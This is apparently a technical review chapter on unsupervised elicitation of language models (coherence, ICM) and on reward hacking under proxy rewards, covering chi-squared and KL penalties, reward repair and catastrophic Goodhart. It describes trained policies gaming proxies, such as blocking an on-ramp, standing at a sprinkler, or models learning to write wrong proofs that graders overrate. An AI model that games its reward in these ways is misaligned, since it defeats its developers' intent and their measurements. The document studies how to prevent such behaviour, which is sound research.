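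### Debate, bootstrapping and internal coherence maximization

Qiu and colleagues use coherence to explain three earlier methods. One is debate, in which one copy of a model argues for a claim and another argues against it. If each new argument is a sample conditioned on the opponent's last one, debate is Gibbs sampling with two questions. This version has no judge to pick a winner. The equivalence also requires the two sides to take turns. In the paper's pseudocode they reply simultaneously, so neither of the latest two arguments is a response to the other, and over time the two become independent draws. In the sauce example at β = 1, simultaneous replies would put mayonnaise on exactly one of the two foods about 42% of the time, although the prior gives those pairs almost no probability.

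In simple bootstrapping, the model answers the questions one after another and keeps each answer in its prompt. At β = 1 this produces an exact sample from the prior, so it favours coherent sets only as much as the prior does. For β near 1 it approximates Gibbs sampling, but less accurately as β moves away from 1.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which scores a set of labels by mutual predictability, the sum of the log-probabilities of each label given all the others, earlier and later. For the mayonnaise pair this score is zero, the highest possible, because each answer makes the other certain. It would still be zero if the prior gave the pair a probability of only 0.01, but the pair's coherence would fall to −6.6, because only coherence penalises a set for being improbable as a whole. The bounds for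 coherence therefore don't apply to ICM, although the two scores rank sets similarly when there are many questions that depend only weakly on one another.

Giving every example the same label also makes labels easy to predict. ICM therefore subtracts a penalty from its score for each violation of a simple rule, such as that two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right.

The search starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, assigns the label that is most probable under the model given the other labels, and fixes any rule violations. If the score rises, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it keeps the change with a probability that is lower for larger drops and declines as the search goes on.

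### What ICM achieved

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained Llama models on ICM's labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on other labels. The tasks were to judge solutions to GSM8K problems, to judge answers in TruthfulQA (a set of questions about common misconceptions), and to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses from the Alpaca dataset. They added a task on which the model does much better than people, which was to tell which of two blog posts a man wrote. These are the accuracies:

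| Task | Benchmark's correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Blog authors | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

On all three tasks that had correct labels, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels scored within about one percentage point of models fine-tuned on the correct ones. Before fine-tuning, the same models had scored between 48% and 60% on the first three tasks. Human annotators scored about 60% on the blog posts. The result on Alpaca is more modest than it looks, because each human training label came from one person, while the test labels were majority votes among four.

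Wen and colleagues also made sets of labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had mistakes in random places. Models given these labels as examples did clearly worse. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes are probably systematic, and a student model copies systematic mistakes most easily.

The largest experiment used reinforcement learning to train two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One used a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled by ICM, and the other used one trained on Anthropic's human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus rated the two assistants equally on average, with the ICM assistant ahead on chat and safety and behind on maths and code. In a direct test of the two reward models, the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% on two difficult sets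 of comparisons, where most other reward models scored close to chance.

ICM fails when little in the pretrained model indicates what the developer wants. Wen and colleagues showed this with an imagined reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem is better, and ICM's labels matched the reader's taste no better than chance. The model can surely recognize the word "sun", but nothing connects it with the quality of a poem.

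### When something else is easier to predict than the truth

A pretrained model may also represent the truth well but represent something else more strongly. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets where this happens. They tested a form of bootstrapping instead of ICM, in which the model labels the examples repeatedly, each time with its previous labels in the prompt. They chose it because Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues had found, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, that it was about as accurate as ICM and used much less compute. They also tested several methods that read answers from a model's internal activations.

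One test used pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, but the labels from almost every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. A proof-grading model could make a similar mistake, for instance by sorting proofs by how confident they sound.

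Unsupervised methods also did poorly on rare cases. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe computer commands, none scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones, where 0.5 is chance. Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no correct answer. Every method that used no labels for this mixture was about as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

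These results don't measure ICM itself, whose consistency rules might help in some of the tests. In the LessWrong discussion *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, people who had replicated ICM thought the rules matter more than Wen and colleagues claim. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, ICM without the rules did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it nearly always gave every example the same label. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion also reported that ICM failed on a dataset of news articles, possibly because of an odd prompt format. A developer without labels wouldn't have noticed any of these failures.

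### How much probability good answers need

All these methods choose among answers that already have some probability under the pretrained model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening and analyse the resources it requires. In their main case, the reward is the model's own log-probability, and training aims to make the model reliably give the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability.

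If the base model gives that answer a probability of p, a developer needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Huang and colleagues study learners that can only sample from the base model and evaluate the samples. They prove that the number of samples such a learner needs grows in proportion to the average of 1/p over the questions, up to logarithmic factors. A few hard questions can account for most of this average. If p is 0.5 on 99% of questions and 0.0001 on the rest, the average is about 102, and the hard 1% contributes 100 of it. Reinforcement learning that explores beyond the base model's usual answers can avoid this dependence under further assumptions.

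Long answers make the requirement hard to meet. A model that gives each of the 500 tokens in a short proof a probability of 0.9 gives the whole proof a probability of about 10⁻²³. Whole sets of answers have the same problem. In the worked example, the prior produces the complete correct set about once in 10³⁰ samples, even in the favourable case of 100 bits. Gibbs sampling changes one answer at a time instead of waiting for the complete set to appear at once, but this removes any guarantee about how long the search will take.

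### Priors that are coherent but wrong

Like majority voting, sharpening makes a model worse on any question where its most probable answer is wrong. Coherence can correct such a mistake if the answers to other questions make it less probable, but this can fail when a misconception affects a whole topic, because the false answers support one another.

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 questions concern such a topic. The prior assigns 98% probability to the set of answers that follows the misconception and 2% to the correct set. Given a few answers of either kind, it predicts the rest with near certainty. The correct answers to all 500 questions then take only 5.6 more bits to encode than the false ones, but maximising coherence still gets all 500 wrong. ICM's score is nearly the same for both sets, because each answer is almost certain given the others in its set, so the random initial labels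 could decide which set it chooses.

Labels would solve this problem. About 100 of the 2,000 labelled questions would be on the topic, so the false set would lose 5 percentage points of labelled accuracy. If the other 9,500 answers take 100 bits, the correct set's penalty is only 0.6 points higher. The objective with labels would therefore choose the correct set, even with only 13 labelled questions on the topic.

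Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining already rules out most coherent falsehoods, because they contradict so much of the training text. ICM's 91% on TruthfulQA supports this for popular misconceptions that many writers have corrected. Qiu and colleagues concede that the method can settle on a falsehood if the correct answers take more bits than an average set drawn from the prior. But it can also do so when the correct answers take fewer bits than average. Suppose a prior gives a false set a probability of 0.5, the correct set 0.3, and 200 other sets 0.001 each. The correct set takes 1.7 bits and the average set 3.0, but the method chooses the false set because it takes only 1 bit.

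Moral questions are harder still, because people disagree about which labels are correct. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to three moral benchmarks for this reason in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. Several moral outlooks may each be coherent, and a search for coherence favours whichever one the pretraining text made most predictable. Labels help to choose between these outlooks only if the labellers don't share the pretrained model's mistakes.

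## Proxy reward with a chi-squared penalty for leaving the base policy

A developer who can't get correct answers may still be able to score a model's behaviour with a rough measure of what they want. For example, a grading model could score proofs that have no Lean version, and reinforcement learning could train a proof-writing model to raise that score. The score is a proxy reward, and the true reward is whether the proof is correct. If training pushes the score high enough, the proof-writing model may learn to write wrong proofs that the grader scores highly.

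Researchers call this failure reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it formally and proves a lower bound on the true reward. A developer can optimise this bound instead of the proxy alone.

### When a proxy counts as hacked

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the base policy is the one training starts from, such as ordinary human driving or a language model that has only learned to imitate examples. A reward function is a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on a proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy.

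Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The comparison with the base policy excludes cases where training ends with a policy that is far from the best but better than the base policy, since the developer has still gained something.

One of the paper's examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers near a motorway on-ramp. The true reward is the negative total commute time, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy learns to stop an autonomous car on the on-ramp permanently. Cars on the motorway then never slow down to let others in, so the average speed rises, while the cars behind the stopped one wait indefinitely.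 Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation measured on their driving does not account for it.

The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. Laidlaw and colleagues note that an earlier definition of an unhackable proxy was much stricter, because only rescaled copies of the true reward satisfied it.

### Measuring where a policy goes

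To compare a new policy with the base policy, the method uses their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each situation s taking each action a, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

The discount factor γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, what happens after 100 steps counts about 37% as much as what happens at the start. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

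A policy's average reward is the sum of μ(s, a) times the reward R(s, a). Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same under every reward function, including one that nobody can observe. If the occupancy measures differ only a little, the unseen reward can still differ a lot, but only if it varies strongly in the places where they differ. The chi-squared divergence turns this into a usable limit:

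$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a))^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

This equals the average ratio minus one. Dividing by the base policy's share makes the penalty large when the trained policy often does what the base policy rarely does.

### Deriving the bound

We standardize each reward by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken under the base policy. This gives z for the true reward and z̃ for the proxy. The true gain and the proxy gain are the averages of z and z̃ under the new policy, so both are measured in standard deviations and are zero for the base policy.

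Now consider the difference z̃ − rz. Under the base policy its average is zero and its variance is 1 + r² − 2r², or 1 − r². Under the new policy, its average is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of distribution can move the average of any quantity by at most its original standard deviation times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. So

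$$\text{proxy gain} - r\cdot\text{true gain} \;\le\; \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

and rearranging gives the theorem:

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The theorem applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does. Otherwise χ² is infinite and the bound is vacuous.

A developer optimises the right-hand side by maximising the average proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. The penalty weight λ is zero for a perfect proxy and grows as the correlation r weakens.

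Unlike the critic's bound, this one stays true throughout training because it covers every policy that meets the condition, and r depends only on the two rewards and the base policy.

A copy of the base policy has zero proxy gain and zero divergence, so its bound is zero. A policy that fully maximises the objective has a bound of at least zero, so it can't earn less true reward than the base policy.

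### How much correlation the guarantee needs

Suppose training raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations at a divergence of χ² = 4. If r is 0.8, the penalty is √(0.36 × 4), or 1.2, and the guaranteed true gain is (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. If r is 0.5, the penalty is 1.73 and the bound is −0.46. The policy may still be better than the base policy, but the theorem allows it to be almost half a standard deviation worse. At this proxy gain and divergence, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if r is above about 0.66.

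A weaker correlation lowers the largest gain the bound can guarantee, despite the factor 1/r, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². The bound is therefore at most √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r. With χ² = 4, that is 1.0 for r = 0.8 and 0.54 for r = 0.5.

The theorem may guarantee no gain even when the model improves. Suppose a proof-writing model is right half the time, and training raises this to 90% without changing the distribution among right proofs or among wrong ones. The true gain is 40 percentage points, or 0.8 standard deviations, χ² is 0.64, and the proxy gain is 0.8r. At r = 0.8 the bound is 0.2 standard deviations, so the theorem guarantees only 10 of the 40 points. At r = 0.7 it guarantees none. For any improvement of this kind, the bound is positive only if r is above about 0.71.

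Laidlaw and colleagues show that a better search can't remove this limitation. For every r between 0 and 1, they construct a case where some policy improves on the base policy in both rewards but no policy makes the bound positive. They also construct, for every r, a case where maximising the bound leads to the best possible policy, so how useful the bound is depends on the task.

### Estimating a correlation with an unseen reward

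The value of r depends on the true reward, which the developer can't observe in general. The theorem makes this problem easier to handle without removing it. Because r concerns the base policy's behaviour and not the new policy's, a developer can collect that behaviour before training and pay experts to judge a sample of it. The divergence then accounts for the change in behaviour that training causes.

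Suppose mathematicians mark 100 of the base model's proofs, and their marks have a correlation of 0.8 with the grading model's scores. A standard 95% confidence interval for r runs from about 0.72 to 0.86. If r is 0.72, the guaranteed gain in the earlier example falls from 0.375 to about 0.15.

If the proxy was learned from judged examples, its prediction error gives a similar estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the correlation r is at least 1 − ε if the proxy's mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward. For example, an error of 20% of the variance implies a correlation of at least 0.8.

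Rare disastrous actions can make either estimate much too high. Suppose one action in 10,000 has a true reward 200 standard deviations below the average but an ordinary proxy score. These actions raise the variance of the true reward fivefold and lower r from 0.8 to 0.36, but a sample of 100 actions has a 99% chance of containing none of them. The judgements must also reflect the true reward, because if the mathematicians overlook a type of error, the estimate measures the proxy's correlation with their marks instead.

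### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties based on chi-squared and on KL divergence. They applied each to the occupancy measures and, separately, to the action distributions, which are the probabilities with which a policy chooses its actions in a given situation. Besides the traffic simulator, they used these environments:

- In pandemic mitigation, the policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population, and the proxy omits the political cost.
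- In glucose monitoring, the policy gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, while the proxy gives priority to the cost of insulin.
- In RLHF, a 1.4-billion-parameter language model trains on scores from a reward model with 70 million parameters. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.
- In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also rewards it for standing at a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

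The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the penalty strength that worked best for each method. Higher is better, and the figures for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
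| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | – | 7.62 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

For occupancy, the table shows the better of two versions, one that compares only situations and one that compares situations and actions together. The theorem covers the first version when the reward depends only on the situation. The 7.62 for tomatoes comes from the paper's full results, because its main table gives a lower figure, 7.07, for the same method.

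Without a penalty, training on the proxy led to reward hacking in all five environments. With an occupancy penalty, the policy beat the base policy in all four environments where the researchers tried one. Training directly on the true reward didn't give the best result in the tomato environment, probably because that training was imperfect.

In RLHF, the chi-squared penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a difference smaller than the KL result's standard deviation of 0.27 between runs. Chi-squared was much less sensitive to penalty strength. It beat the base policy's 16.37 at every tested strength from 0.0008 to 0.08, whereas KL did so only at 0.025 and 0.08. GPT-4o mini preferred the chi-squared models' answers to the base model's 52% to 54% of the time, depending on the run. For KL, the median was 51.5%, but one run fell to 12%. KL penalises rare events less strongly than chi-squared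 does, which also limits its theoretical guarantees.

These results show that the penalty can work, but the researchers chose each strength by looking at the true reward. The results therefore don't show that a developer without access to it could have set the penalty correctly. In the RLHF experiments, even the "true" reward was a proxy, a larger reward model that the researchers found could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

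The penalty is also an estimate. A second network learns to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and its output approximates the log ratio of their occupancy measures. To keep training stable, the researchers cap the penalty and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimate χ². The discarded values include those from the rare events that contribute most to χ², so a bound computed from this estimate could be too optimistic.

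### Why similar actions can lead to different outcomes

A penalty on actions is much easier to compute than one on occupancy, because the developer can read the action probabilities directly from the two policies. In glucose monitoring, however, the best result from an action penalty with either divergence was −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6, while the best occupancy penalty reached −47.6.

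The effects of insulin doses accumulate. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time to save money differs little from the base policy at any single step, but over many steps the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range. The base policy rarely leads to such levels, so an occupancy penalty detects the drift.

A simplified example shows how large the effect can be. A patient starts in a safe state, and at each step the base policy has a 1% chance of making a choice that moves them permanently into a dangerous state. The new policy doubles the chance to 2%. At γ = 0.99, this raises the discounted share of time in danger from 50% to 66%. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' choices is only about 0.01, but the divergence between their occupancy measures is about 0.11. If each step is divided into ten, with chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and γ = 0.999, the divergence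 between choices falls to about 0.001, while the discounted share of time in danger hardly changes.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no penalty on actions alone can provide the guarantee. Their result covers a broad family of divergences, including KL and chi-squared, scaled or transformed by any increasing function. For each such penalty, there is an environment in which some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy but earns less true reward.

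The two kinds of penalty are the same when a language model gives one response to one prompt, because each episode is then a single action, so the RLHF column has no separate results for occupancy. The penalties can differ for a model that works over many turns with tools, because the results of its earlier actions determine what it encounters later.

### A weak base policy

In pandemic mitigation, the base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used against COVID-19. Its true reward is −12.26, and a policy trained on the true reward reaches −2.65. The best policy trained with a penalty reaches −10.24, which closes 21% of the gap. The best such policies close 84% of the gap in traffic and 86% in glucose monitoring.

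The −10.24 result came from a KL penalty on occupancy, which the theorem doesn't apply to. The best result with a chi-squared penalty was −10.68, or 16% of the way.

A good pandemic policy probably spends much of its time in situations that the imitated strategies rarely produced. Reaching these situations makes χ² large, so the objective increases only if the proxy gain is also large. A penalty strong enough to prevent hacking can therefore also prevent most of the possible improvement.

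The guarantee on the level of performance is also weak when the base policy is far below the best possible true reward. Suppose the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.375 standard deviations. If the base policy is within two standard deviations of the best, the new policy is within 1.625. If the base policy is ten standard deviations below the best, the new policy could still be up to 9.625 below it.

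### Repairing the proxy instead

A developer with a weak base policy could try to correct the proxy, so that training no longer has to stay close to that policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) propose a way to do this with human judgements in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They assume that a proxy is often wrong about only a few kinds of behaviour, so fixing it should take fewer judgements than learning a reward from scratch.

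The method adds a learned correction to the proxy. In each round, reinforcement learning trains a policy on the current corrected reward. A person then compares examples of its behaviour with examples from the base policy and chooses the better one in each pair. This comparison is likely to expose any way the new policy has found to exploit the reward. A network then updates the correction to fit all the choices so far.

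More than one correction can fit the person's choices. Suppose the proxy gives 10 points to blocking the on-ramp and 6 to ordinary driving, but the person prefers ordinary driving. The correction could raise the score of ordinary driving above 10 or lower the score of blocking below 6. Raising the score of ordinary driving would reward whatever the base policy does, including its mistakes. The method therefore adds a term to the loss that keeps the correction close to zero on the preferred behaviour, which favours lowering the score of the rejected one. Another term keeps the correction close to zero on both behaviours when the proxy already ranks them correctly. Both terms fade over the rounds, in case the proxy makes a different kind of error.

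Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, with three runs of each method. It matched or beat every alternative in all four, including training on the proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties and learning a reward from human choices alone. In every environment except traffic, it was clearly ahead of the others after only two updates. Removing the two extra terms from the loss made performance lower and less stable.

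The final policies outperformed the base policy in every case. The method still matched or beat the alternatives when the base policy was a randomly initialised network, so it needs a base policy for comparison, but that policy does not have to be good.

Its theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it earns at least as much true reward as the base policy. This guarantees almost nothing if the base policy is random. The proof also assumes that people make no mistakes, that they compare every possible pair of examples, and that their choices depend on how far each example falls short of the best possible behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that this last assumption is strong for comparisons of complete episodes.

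The experiments used simulated judgements, based on the true reward with some random errors, rather than human ones. A person may not immediately recognise a bad pandemic policy or a harmful course of insulin, which the simulation could identify from the true reward. In glucose monitoring, the repaired reward improved the policy at first, but longer training eventually made it worse again.

### Preparing for the worst compatible reward

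Without human judgements, a developer knows only that the true reward has some correlation r with the proxy. Many reward functions have that correlation. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train the policy to maximise the lowest reward it could earn under any of them, which they call max-min optimisation.

The worst case has an exact formula. In standard units, any compatible true reward is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some part that is uncorrelated with the proxy under the base policy. The first part contributes r times the proxy gain, whatever the true reward is. In the worst case, the second part is lowest exactly where the new policy goes more often than the base policy. The total change in behaviour has size √χ², but some of that change is what produced the proxy gain. Only the rest can do damage through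 the second part, so

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; r\cdot\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\left(\chi^2 - (\text{proxy gain})^2\right)}$$

For the earlier policy, with a proxy gain of 1.5 and χ² = 4, the new bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.41 at r = 0.8, compared with 0.375 from the first bound. At r = 0.5 it gives −0.40 instead of −0.46. The new bound is tighter, but it is positive for exactly the same policies as the first, so it can guarantee a larger improvement but can't certify any additional policies.

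Liu and colleagues compared max-min training with Laidlaw and colleagues' chi-squared penalty on occupancy. The set-ups in this comparison differed somewhat from the originals, so the scores can't be compared with those in the previous table. The worst-case columns show the lowest compatible gain over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. They exclude behaviour that the base policy never showed.

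| | Base policy | Penalty | Max-min | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −28 | −1.7 |
| RLHF | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |

Max-min training had the better worst case in all five environments, often by a large factor. Under the true reward, it was better in two environments and worse in three. Protecting against every compatible reward can lower performance when the true reward isn't the worst one. In the pandemic runs, the ordinary penalty did worse than the base policy, although Laidlaw and colleagues had reported an improvement.

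Every figure in the worst-case columns is negative, so none of these policies had a guaranteed improvement. A copy of the base policy would have scored zero, so training didn't find the best solution to its objective. Errors in estimating the occupancy ratio are a likely cause. When Liu and colleagues trained the second network more thoroughly but kept the ordinary penalty, the worst case improved in all four environments where they tried this.

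They also tested a version that considers only true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with no negative weights. When the features were those in the proxy, the worst case was a gain of 0.20 standard deviations in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When they were those in the true reward, some of which the proxy omits, such as the political cost of lockdowns, the worst case was a loss of 0.12 in traffic and 0.17 in the pandemic. The positive guarantee therefore depended on knowing which features matter.

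Choosing r remains a problem for both methods. In traffic, only two of the nine values that Liu and colleagues tried, 0.3 and 0.4, produced a max-min policy better than the base policy. They propose choosing the value with the best worst case, which selects 0.3 in traffic. But a higher r excludes more of the possible rewards, so worst cases calculated at different values of r aren't strictly comparable. For the tomatoes, r = 0.1 and r = 0.4 gave almost the same worst case, −1.34 and −1.37, while the true rewards were 0.13 and 8.24.

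## The KL penalty used to train language models, and where its protection ends

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually keep it close to the base model with a KL penalty instead of a chi-squared one. The guarantee for correlated proxies requires a limit on chi-squared divergence, and limiting KL divergence doesn't ensure that.

### The objective and its solution

With π₀ as the base model, π as the trained model and R̃(x) as the proxy reward for output x, training maximises

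$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\tilde R(x)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution has an exact formula, in which Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the base model as a prior, the exponential as the evidence for each output, and π\* as the posterior. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, applies the formula to pairs of outputs. If two outputs are equally probable under the base model and the proxy reward is 2 points higher for one of them, then at β = 0.5 the optimal model produces the higher-scoring output about 55 times (e⁴) as often. This holds whether the 2 points reflect better quality or an error in the reward model.

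*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the optimal model's gain in proxy reward is β times the sum of KL(π\*‖π₀) and KL(π₀‖π\*). The gain in true reward also depends on the proxy's errors.

### What a limit on KL guarantees

Call the proxy reward minus the true reward the error. The true gain is then the proxy gain minus the rise in the average error, so a developer needs a limit on that rise. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved such a limit for rewards with sub-Gaussian tails, whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. The same argument applied to the error gives

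$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{proxy gain} - \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

If the error always lies within a range of width w, σ can be set to w/2. With σ = 0.5 and a KL divergence of 2 nats, the average error can rise by at most 1, so a proxy gain of 1.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.5.

The proof uses a standard inequality. For any t > 0,

$$t\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\text{error}] \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{t\cdot\text{error}}\right]$$

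If the error is light-tailed, the last term is finite for some t, so limiting the KL divergence also limits the average error. The inequality gives no limit when the error is heavy-tailed, because the last term is then infinite for every t.

### A rare output that the proxy overrates

Suppose the base model writes a nonsensical proof one time in a million, and the trained model writes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, and the chi-squared divergence is about 100. If the grading model's score for this proof is 1,000 points too high, the proxy reward rises by 10 with no improvement in the true reward. At β = 1, the penalty offsets only 0.08 of those 10 points.

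The KL bound still holds here, but it is too loose to be useful. The error has a range of 1,000, so the bound allows its average to rise by about 203, when it actually rose by 10. Under the base model, the error's standard deviation is only 1. If the error were normally distributed with that standard deviation, its average could rise by at most 0.4 at the same KL divergence. The chi-squared bound multiplies the standard deviation by √χ², which gives exactly 10.

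If all other outputs have the same proxy reward, the formula for π\* implies that the optimal model writes the nonsensical proof 99.8% of the time, even at β = 50, so training would not stop at 1%. Keeping the proof to 1% of outputs requires a β of about 108. With a penalty that strong, a real improvement of one point makes an output less than 1% more probable relative to the others, so the model learns almost nothing useful.

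### Heavy-tailed reward error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the gap can be unlimited when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model and has a finite average, then for any KL limit above zero and any target for the average proxy reward, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

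One can construct such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scoring above it to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of these outputs scores at least t, so the average rises by about c or more. Suppose the base model's chance of scoring above x is 1/x³, and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, 1% of the new policy's outputs exceed it, up from one in a billion, and the KL divergence is 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, one in 100,000 outputs exceeds it and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats, but the average still rises by at least 10. If the chance of scoring above x were e^(−x) instead, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats at both thresholds.

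A second theorem shows that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average can't rise noticeably when KL is close to zero. A heavy-tailed error therefore allows policies with an enormous proxy reward and no noticeable gain in true reward over the base model. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, the theorem describes a failure to improve. A large loss with almost no KL divergence is also possible if the true reward has a heavy lower tail, because the same construction can make rare disasters more common.

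These policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence are more likely to both keep growing. They consider the failure more likely when a developer adjusts β to hold KL near a fixed target, as some methods do. Capping the proxy reward prevents it from growing without limit, but the cap can itself be a mistake. For example, if a stock-trading model's rewards are capped, training may penalize a huge loss no more than a large one.

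The opposite happens if the error is independent of the true reward and both have thin enough tails. The optimal model then favours high true reward exactly as it would if the proxy had no error. If the true reward is normally distributed, its expected value rises by its variance divided by β, so a weaker penalty always raises it further. Kwa and colleagues state this result for light tails in general, but an optimum exists at every β only if the tails are thinner than every exponential.

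The error's independence from true quality matters a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, true quality has a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact except for middling answers, between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality. But if a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold, almost all of them are middling ones with large errors once the threshold is high enough. As the threshold rises, their average quality approaches 1, the top of the middling range (the paper gives the limit as 0), instead of growing indefinitely.

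### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling-7B-alpha and one based on Pythia-1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama-7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except Starling's scores for random tokens, which were ambiguous.

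Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling rates highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, while the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. In the nonsensical proof example, by contrast, a divergence of 0.08 nats was enough for a gain of 10 points.

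These results suggest light-tailed errors but don't establish them. The researchers measured the proxy reward, not its error, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Earlier experiments also found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues' preferred explanation is that the errors depend on the true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect learned rewards has worked as well as it has.

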